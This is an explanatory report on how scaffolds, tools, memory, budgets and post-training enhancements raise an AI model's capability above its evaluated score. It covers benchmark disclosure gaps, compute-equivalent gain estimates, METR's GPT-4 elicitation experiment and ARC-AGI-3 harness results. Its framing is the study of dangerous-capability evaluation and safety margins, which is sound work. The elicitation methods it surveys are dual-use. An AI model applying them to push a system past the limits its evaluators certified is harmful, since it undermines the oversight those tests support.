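# How scaffolding and orchestration raise AI capability above a model's evaluated level

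## What a model evaluation measures and what surrounds the model in use

An AI model evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what a trained model can do. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and companies and governments use some of them to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. The model is a network whose weights, the numbers that training produces, stay fixed afterwards. People nearly always use it through a program that feeds it input, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, stores what it has done so far and stops it at some point. In some products, several models share the work. Changing any of this can change the result even when the weights stay the same. For instance, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, inside a standardized program and 55.4% inside Anthropic's own product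 Claude Code, according to figures collected in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

### One task in an agent loop

Suppose a programmer opens Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding assistant, and types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" (the file that introduces a software project). According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex puts this request at the end of a longer input to the model, called the prompt. The rest of the prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the programmer, and the name of the current folder.

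The model outputs some reasoning and a tool call, which is text in a fixed format requesting the command that prints the README. The model has not yet read any file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model outputs a message to the programmer instead of a tool call (here, a line reporting that the diagram is in place). Codex then returns control to the programmer. Each pass lengthens the prompt, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the prompt passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there.

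*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the same division of labour. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding software checks it, then either rejects it or runs it and returns the result.

OpenAI wrote Codex, but other people can change the outcome at nearly every step. The programmer can replace the built-in instructions with their own file and loosen or tighten the permissions. They can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI software to outside tools and data. Codex does not confine those tools to its protected environment, and whoever runs them can change what they offer mid-conversation. The programmer can also connect Codex to a different server, and so to a different model. Because the code is open source, anyone with the skill can rewrite the loop.

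The company that hosts a model can also affect how it performs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss through several hosts. One host did not correctly receive the setting for how much the model should reason, and all three reasoning levels performed the same there.

The *scaffold* is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools, keeps its memory and decides when to stop. Many authors call it a "harness". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more loosely as "additional software built to help AI models and systems perform certain tasks". A *deployed system* is the combination of model or models, scaffold, tools, budget and safeguards that someone actually uses.

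*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, uses the word a little more widely, for bringing out whatever level of capability the evaluation is about, which need not be the maximum. *Uplift* is the difference between a system's performance and that of the same model in a stated baseline setup. (The word has another use in "human uplift studies", where researchers measure how much an AI system helps people compared with, say, an internet search.)

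The boundary of the scaffold is not entirely clear. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six allocations of machine resources and described this as measuring the effect of the scaffold. If the memory limit leaves no headroom, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded, which lowers the score for a reason that has little to do with the model.

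### What a score fixes

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as B(M, H), for a model M in a scaffold H. This report writes it as B(M, H, b), where b is the budget, the limit on a run's tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), steps, hours or attempts. Zhang and colleagues count the budget as part of the scaffold, which is defensible, but this report treats it separately because a user can raise it without changing the software.

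Every test requires choosing all three. Even a multiple-choice exam needs a template that tells the model how to answer and a limit on the answer's length. Epoch AI found a different template in each of four widely used implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The choice hardly matters here, since gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% across templates and sampling settings, a difference that could be due to chance with only 198 questions. On tasks that run through an agent loop, Epoch AI judges that the scaffold has a larger effect than any other choice in the benchmark's setup.

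The scaffold can also change what a score measures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares setups that differ in how many important decisions the scaffold takes over from the model. Average scores are highest when the scaffold handles every critical step, but the models all score the same. Differences appear when the model must do everything, including writing and submitting the final records, though the weakest models' scores then combine bad decisions with clerical errors. The paper concludes that "a number quoted without its scaffolding level is not interpretable". That seems too strong for a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond but about right for long agent tasks.

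Most published results name the model but omit details of how it was tested. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 reported results covering 5,816 models. It grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of these combinations lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the sampling temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results for the same combination, developers filled in none of these fields and outside parties filled in 16.6%. The audit used structured records in a community repository, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in running text might count as missing. Disclosure looks little better in academic papers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that among papers on reasoning models, which can write out long working before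 they answer, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

The omission can mislead in subtle ways. A chart in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) plots benchmark scores over time, one point per model, but the fact that some of the newer models also had better scaffolds and more computation during the test appears only in the caption. Test conditions can also differ under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI notes on its page for *SWE-bench Verified*, a test built from real software bugs, that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and that it runs 484 of the 500 problems. Scores for the same M from before and after the upgrade therefore reflect a different H.

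Some benchmarks do specify the full setup. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which has AI agents build climate models, gives each run six hours and ranks complete systems, so a difference between two systems doesn't show which model is better. NIST, the US standards agency, was still collecting comments on its draft guidance in early 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

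### Three sources of a gap between test and use

A deployed system can do better than its model's published score even when the evaluation was faultless. People tend to blame the evaluators for this gap, and sometimes they are right. Distinguishing poor evaluation from other causes matters because it is the only one that better testing can fix.

**Under-elicitation** occurs when an evaluator does not use existing scaffolds and settings that would have raised the model's score. In the notation, B(M, H, b) is lower than the highest value that any scaffold available at the time would have given. The cause can be as mundane as the choice of interface. Epoch AI relays a report from the developer MiniMax that its model's score on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, differed by 23 percentage points depending on whether the evaluator used MiniMax's own interface or the common one modelled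 on OpenAI's.

Small losses can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each keep 95% of a system's performance, and the losses are independent, 63% remains (0.95 to the ninth power). They call independence a simplification, since in practice one setting can make up for another.

An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will instead overstate the model's capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end.

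**Later enhancement** occurs when someone invents a better scaffold after a model has been evaluated. The new scaffold raises the highest score the model can reach without changing its weights. Even an evaluator who found the best setup available at the time could not have tested a scaffold that did not yet exist. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) shows how routine such enhancement could become. It describes experiments in which one model is instructed to build a scaffold for another by inspecting sample cases, writing the scaffold, studying the failures, and revising it, and then to run the result on a hidden test set.

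If the evaluator could have afforded a larger budget, the test under-elicited the model. A budget that became affordable only when prices fell is closer to a later enhancement.

A combination of models may have capabilities that no single model has. Guo and colleagues describe scaffolds that run several models and choose which one acts at each step, with separate models for planning, coding or checking. A system that combines two models has a score B({M₁, M₂}, H, b), which can exceed what either model reaches alone in any scaffold. An evaluator could perfectly elicit the capabilities of M₁ and M₂ separately and still not have measured those of the pair.

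In practice, a better tool can be hard to distinguish from a second participant. Zhang and colleagues cite WarpGrep, a search "subagent" to which the main model delegates its searches. Adding it raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of two leading models. WarpGrep could count as either a tool or a participant. The cause of a gain also can't be determined from two scores alone, such as 50% at release and 60% a year later. Identifying it requires a record of which scaffolds and settings were available on the test date and which models took part.

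### Uplift from what?

The size of an uplift depends on the baseline setup. To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues ran three models of similar strength in three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 50 steps per problem. The minimal scaffold could not shorten a long history, retry a failed tool call or check the work. The improved one compressed the history and retried failures. The full one added self-checks at every step, detection of repeated actions, and rollback to an earlier state. The first three columns of numbers below give the scores in per cent, and the last two give the gains calculated from them, with relative gains in brackets.

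| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Full over minimal | Full over improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 points (25%) | 9.0 points (16%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 points (15%) | 5.0 points (9%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 points (16%) | 1.5 points (3%) |

Kimi K2.6 scores 8.5 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal baseline, but only 1.5 points higher than with the improved baseline, so the scaffold's apparent benefit depends heavily on the baseline chosen. With two runs per cell, the 1.5-point difference amounts to three extra successes in 200 attempts and could easily be luck. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on its problems.

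Percentage points and relative gains also come apart. A rise from 2% to 6% is four points, and it is also a tripling. A rise from 90% to 95% is five points and a relative gain of under 6%, yet it halves the failures, which may be what a user cares about most. Writers do not always make clear which they mean. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds makes "up to an 11% difference" for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and Zhang and colleagues restate this as 11 percentage points. That is probably the right reading, but for a model scoring 60%, a relative gain of 11% would be less than seven points. (Another unit, compute-equivalent gain, expresses an improvement as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it.)

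The right baseline depends on what one wants to know. Epoch AI recommends a simple standard scaffold for comparing models with each other, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. The sensible baseline for judging how far a model might exceed its evaluated capability is the setup the evaluator used. If the evaluator already tested the model in a good scaffold, measuring uplift over a bare one will exaggerate the gap.

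### The question for regulation

In this report, a *model certificate* is any official or company finding, based on tests of a model, that the model is acceptable. Test results already serve this purpose to some extent. OpenAI describes tracking progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, which means that results under test conditions carry over to real ones. But the evaluator measured B(M, H, b) only for particular choices of H and b. After release, other people choose the scaffold, the budget and any companion models, and some of what they choose will not have existed at the time of the test.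 What can someone who certifies M based on those scores claim about the systems that others later build on it?

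## Expressing the gains as extra training compute

Anyone who wants to allow for improvements made after a test needs to estimate their size in a unit that is comparable across benchmarks. Percentage points are not, because five points on a mathematics exam and five on a test of general knowledge can represent very different amounts of progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as the common unit. Scores tend to rise fairly regularly with training compute, so one can estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement.

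They applied this to *post-training enhancements*, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. These range from prompting and tools to light fine-tuning (a short round of further training on selected data). The term covers more than scaffolds, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so alters M in the notation B(M, H, b).

### From a score to a multiple of compute

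The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide the two. The *compute-equivalent gain* is CEG = C′/C.

The method assumes efficient training throughout, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that would reach those scores.

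Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and a new prompt raises it by 7 points. The prompt has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^(7/10), or about 5. More generally, a gain of Δ points on a benchmark whose score rises s points per tenfold increase is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(Δ/s). This multiplier is very sensitive to s, so a modest gain can look enormous on a benchmark where extra training hardly helps. If the score rose by only 5 points per tenfold increase, the same 7-point gain would be equivalent to about 25 times the training compute.

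Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers rather than running experiments. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. If the larger model took 20 times the training compute, the enhancement was worth more than a 20-fold increase, because the smaller model beat the larger one rather than just matching it. Many of their values are therefore lower bounds. When the papers had no such pair, the researchers sometimes fitted a line through the available scores and used the formula above.

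The true gain could still be smaller than this lower bound if the larger model's developers trained it inefficiently, because a better-trained model could have reached the same score with less compute. The inventors of each technique also chose the benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues warn that they may have picked ones that favor their work.

### Five kinds of enhancement

The survey sorts enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each, with the one-time compute it requires as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the model (inference compute) as a multiple of what it was before the enhancement.

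| Kind | Case | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS agent | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | Verification | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200× |
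| Data | Cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 on harder mathematics | About 10% | 1× |

**Toolformer** is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights), fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. On question answering, the gain was equivalent to more than 7 times the training compute, but the exact figure is unknown. On translation there was no significant gain, even though the model could call a translator. GPT-3 comes from a different family of models, so some of the gap may have causes other than the tools.

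**Chain-of-thought prompting** uses a few worked examples to get a model to write out its reasoning before answering. On two sets of mathematics word problems, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters gained more from this than from growing to 540 billion parameters, about nine times as many. But Google had undertrained the largest PaLM for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from newer models, seven of eight datasets gave gains equivalent to between 1.2 and 2 times the training compute. On the eighth, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, so the formula returned a meaningless 0.05, even though chain of thought had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points.

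**LATS** (Language Agent Tree Search) is a scaffold that explores several possible actions, tests the results, has the model reflect on its failures and extends the most promising branches. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold. The search goes up to 8 levels deep, with 5 candidates at each level and 2 model calls per candidate, so it uses up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times the inference compute.

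Both numbers are less certain than they appear. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), put the inference cost at about 168 times and report that the developers of LATS confirmed this. They also list four published scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, clearly above the first three and roughly equal to the fourth, so the bound depends on which measurement of GPT-4 one uses.

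**Verification** starts with a model writing 100 solutions to each problem. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned to judge whether a solution is correct, rates them all, and the system submits the highest-rated one. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter version fine-tuned to answer directly. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, one answer from the large model takes about 26 times as much compute as one from the small model, while verification takes 200 times as much. The small system therefore uses nearly eight times as much compute per question as the large model. That difference would matter very little to someone who needs a single dangerous answer, though it would matter a great deal to a company serving millions of users.

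**Data cleaning** produced Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers processed to preserve their mathematical notation. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the two hardest benchmarks tested. It required one-time compute equal to about a tenth of the original training, the most in the survey.

Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. They typically required a one-time use of less than 1% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues concluded that far more people can afford to enhance a frontier model than to train one, and proposed that developers leave a safety buffer for such enhancements when judging a model's dangers.

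The survey's coverage is weakest for scaffolds. It gives a number for only one of its three scaffolding entries, LATS, because there was too little data on the other two. A more basic problem is that a model with no tools cannot browse the web or run code however much compute goes into its training, so C′ doesn't exist for tasks that require either. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but they found little data for this.

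### Combining enhancements

On the benchmark from the earlier example, a calculator and a verifier that are each worth 5 times the compute are together worth 25 times only if their gains of 7 points each add up to 14. Suppose each corrects 7 wrong answers in every 100, but 4 of these are the same answers. Together they correct 10, which is worth 10 times the compute. Enhancements can also help each other, as when a better planner makes more use of a tool.

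Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too few data to measure them. Their estimates for Minerva show how erratic the combined figures are. Minerva's developers also tried majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. This raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6, a factor of 1.2, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On MATH, a harder benchmark, it raised the estimate from 1,700 to 1,200,000, a factor of about 700. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and attribute them to the straight line they fitted.

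Lifland and colleagues needed some rule for combining gains, because they wanted to forecast how far enhancements would raise the capabilities of a model that had been openly released or stolen. They wrote the forecast for SaferAI, an organisation working on AI risk assessment. Their rule sorts the gains of the five kinds from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and gives each one less weight than the one before:

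Total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With M = 1 the rule multiplies all the gains together, and with M = 0 it counts only the largest. They chose M = 0.6 and called it arbitrary. Their running totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these gives about 860 million. The rule gives about 1,200 with M = 0.3, about 45,000 with M = 0.6 and about 2.4 million with M = 0.8. Lifland and colleagues consider all three values defensible.

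They estimated from the growth of this total since 2020 that enhancements had been adding a factor of 10 a year. Other choices of M give factors from 4 to 40. Many of the inputs are also guesses about how much a technique would help on an undefined "average task". The trend doesn't hold inference cost constant either. The forecast is meant to cover enhancements that raise this cost by at most 100 times, but it includes LATS and verification, which by its own figures exceed that limit.

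They did find one case where gains combined well. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they estimated that LATS was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 400, and ReAct, a simpler scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, by about 4. Multiplying these gives 1,600, and their estimate for the pair was about 1,850. The result is less striking in raw scores, where the separate gains were 39 and 9 points and the combined gain was 49, one point more than their sum. The conversion into compute also rests on just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 15 points apart. Davidson and colleagues treat the 39 points as the lead of LATS over ReAct, while the forecast treats them as the lead of LATS over the bare model.

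Lifland and colleagues described their work as incomplete, said experiments were needed, and recommended that future forecasts mostly follow raw performance instead. They also expected gains on any one model to level off, since practically no enhancement could make GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

### A direct test on GPT-4

The experiment closest to what they asked for appeared the same month. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks to find out how large a safety margin evaluators should leave for later enhancements (METR, 2024). The tasks included repairing servers, solving programming puzzles and answering research questions with web access. Each run had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point extra tokens had stopped improving results.

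The experiment measured the effect of OpenAI's work on the model separately from that of METR's own. In the same basic scaffold, GPT-4 straight from its initial training succeeded on 5% of tasks (plus or minus 2 points), while the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (plus or minus 6). METR gives the difference as 26 points, about as much as METR gained by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

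METR then tried to improve the released model's performance. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38% (plus or minus 6), but the increase was not statistically significant.

If the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 represents ten times the compute and is worth about 26 points, then by the formula from the start of this section, METR's 8 points are roughly equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(8/26), or about 2. METR did not make this conversion, which relies on outside guesses about OpenAI's compute and ignores every other difference between the two models. A twofold gain is far below most values in the 2023 survey, probably because many of the surveyed papers began with models that had received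 little or no post-training, whereas METR began with one that OpenAI had already improved a good deal.

Both of METR's gains may be too large. It selected tasks partly because agents of about this strength could do some of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between such agents. It also spent only a day or two getting the untrained model to work as an agent, so the 5% is probably too low. But the gains may also understate what was possible, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface and left several obvious techniques untried. Its tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to optimise the model for dangerous tasks, which would leave outsiders more room to improve it on them. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". The result is decent evidence that a competent team could not easily make GPT-4 far more capable in early 2024,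 but weak evidence about what a better-resourced team could do.

### Enhancements that moved into the model

Developers have since trained several of the 2023 enhancements into the models they release. Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences, which the survey counts as a data enhancement, was already standard practice when the survey appeared. Developers now also train models to produce the tool calls that an agent loop like Codex depends on.

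The clearest case is step-by-step reasoning. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model whose chains of thought it had improved with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. This moved an enhancement from H into M, so anyone who tests o1 is already measuring most of what chain-of-thought prompting could add to an older model.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much extra training compute this change was equivalent to. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's models, used the curve to estimate the compute needed to reach o1's score, and divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the gain was equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks,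 estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

Part of that gain comes from longer answers. Epoch AI separated the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. It assumed that this model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The two effects contributed about equally, and extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The benefit was broader than for most of the 2023 enhancements, but about 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement, including one in which models guess where a photograph was taken.

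Training may not be able to reproduce the gains from every scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained "student" models to reproduce the results of "teacher" models working inside scaffolds. Students the same size as their teachers performed worse, though larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper offers a theoretical explanation that rests on an unproven assumption in complexity theory, NL ⊄ TC⁰. Roughly, the assumption is that no fixed number of parallel steps is enough to solve some search problems, such as deciding whether a route exists through a network. If it holds, a scaffold that carries out a search step by step can solve problems that a model limited to a short chain of thought cannot.

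### Estimates for current models

Nobody seems to have published a compute-equivalent gain for a scaffold around a model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest figures measure something else. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a personal best guess that better algorithms and data together cut the training compute needed for a given capability by about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This covers improvements in training, and the essay says that existing estimates don't fully capture post-training because companies disclose too little about the compute they spend on it. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) repeats the earlier forecast of a factor of 10 a year from enhancements, but advises taking it "very lightly". Lifland looked for comparable data on agent benchmarks and found none he considered good.

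The 2023 values may not hold for newer models, because the gain from a technique can change with the scale of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies training methods, treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a fixed number. Epoch AI reports that in one of the paper's comparisons, the advantage of the modern transformer architecture over an older design grew from 6.3 times to 26 times as training compute rose thirtyfold. The evidence on enhancements is mixed. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, but Lifland and colleagues report that OpenAI said GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does.

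Policymakers have nonetheless had little other evidence to use. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* cites the survey for the claim that enhancements improve a system about as much as 5 times more pre-training would. But Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed exceeded that level on favourable benchmarks, and they based the figure largely on GPT-3, PaLM and other models of that generation.

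## Tools and memory, and the ARC-AGI-3 results

Some of the clearest recent evidence on what tools and memory add to a fixed model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scaffolds differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could still see.

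### How ARC Prize scores the games

On each turn the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and makes one move, which can be a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. The player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its competition.

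The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If a typical first-time human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the first. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first three of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

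Squaring makes these scores easy to misread. A model that finishes every level scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as a person, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. Completing the same levels with 42% fewer actions would triple a model's score. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length or run a program a thousand times without losing points.

### What the model can see of its own past

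In ARC Prize's original setup, the scaffold kept the model's reply after each move but discarded its private reasoning. Suppose that on its tenth move a model reasons at length and works out that one key moves two blocks at once and that both blocks must reach a target. Its reply contains the next move and perhaps a brief note. On the eleventh move, the model receives the new board and a record of its earlier moves and notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it has to work out the game again.

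The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, a method known as rolling truncation. One board takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could never hold more than about 42 boards. Some moves return several boards to show an animation, which fills the space faster. A model deep into a game could therefore lose the moves that had taught it the rules.

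OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two settings affected the performance of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. With *retained reasoning*, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation, so it can still see its plan from move ten at move eleven. With *compaction*, a summary replaces the older history when the conversation gets too long, much as Codex does for programmers. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

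The model did better here while writing fewer tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. Many other scaffolds raise scores by using more computation.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% is not the baseline for this gain because it comes from the semi-private games. Comparing scores across the two sets can reverse a ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with the official 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7% in the official scaffold, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol with both settings on.

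ARC Prize later ran the comparison itself on semi-private games with a newer model. Its Standard harness carries forward only any notes the model includes in its replies. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer built for the model, which for GPT-6 Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The rows below give the setting for how much the model reasons before answering.

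| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

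The second scaffold adds 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Extra reasoning per move hardly matters with full memory but raises the score a great deal without it, perhaps because the model then has to reconstruct so much on each turn. Oddly, the model does better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this. It says in its testing policy that it uses a single run for each score, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column mean little.

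### Adding one feature at a time

Something besides memory was also holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) added features to the official scaffold one after another and tested each version on the public games.

| Scaffold (each row keeps the features above it) | Score |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold, boards as text | 13.33 |
| Boards as images instead | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
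| One continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two note files, with instructions to build up a model of the game | 70.05 |
| An archive of every frame, which the model can look through and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for any pixels the model selects | 99.00 |

The largest step is the change from text to images, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that visual input matters. That is doubtful, because the model performed about as well as with images when they put text boards back into the finished scaffold. A board takes roughly 4,000 tokens as text and 308 as an image, so images leave room for far more history. Some of the 34 points may have come from this extra memory, which the model no longer needed once it had the archive.

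In the third row, higher action limits added 4.3 points, though Han and colleagues also raised the time limit. ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. In the launch paper, it expected this to make a negligible difference, since such slow play earns almost nothing under the formula. But a stopped model also never reaches the later levels, which carry the most weight.

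The size of each gain depends on the order of the steps, so the table's 14-point gain from compaction is not a general estimate of its effect. OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to a scaffold with text boards.

### What a code interpreter adds

A code interpreter lets the model write a program, run it and read the output. Three types of program are most useful in these games. A parser turns the 4,096 cells into a short list of objects and positions. A simulator takes a board and a move and predicts the next board. A search program tries sequences of moves in the simulator until one wins, and the model then plays that sequence in the real game. ARC-AGI-3's scoring doesn't count the moves tried in the simulator. The model can also reuse all three programs on later turns instead of repeating the same reasoning each time.

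A simulator is only useful if its rules are right, and checking them requires a record of what happened. The scaffold in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes every action and the resulting board to a log file, which can run to 320,000 lines, and the model searches the file with code. In one game, Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote a script to replay its recorded moves through its own simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had got wrong.

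Fox and colleagues tested how much each tool contributed to GPT-5.5's score on the public games, with at most 500 actions per game. With the log and read-only file access, the model scored 23.1%. Adding a text-search tool raised the score to 27.2%, Python raised it to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2%. The last increase is small enough to be due to chance.

The same model with all the tools but no log scored 24.0%. That is about as well as it did with the full log but no code interpreter, and much worse than it did with both. The game m0r0, in which the player steers two blocks through a maze, shows why. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulator, searched for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. In games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters, both versions did well and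 the log made little difference.

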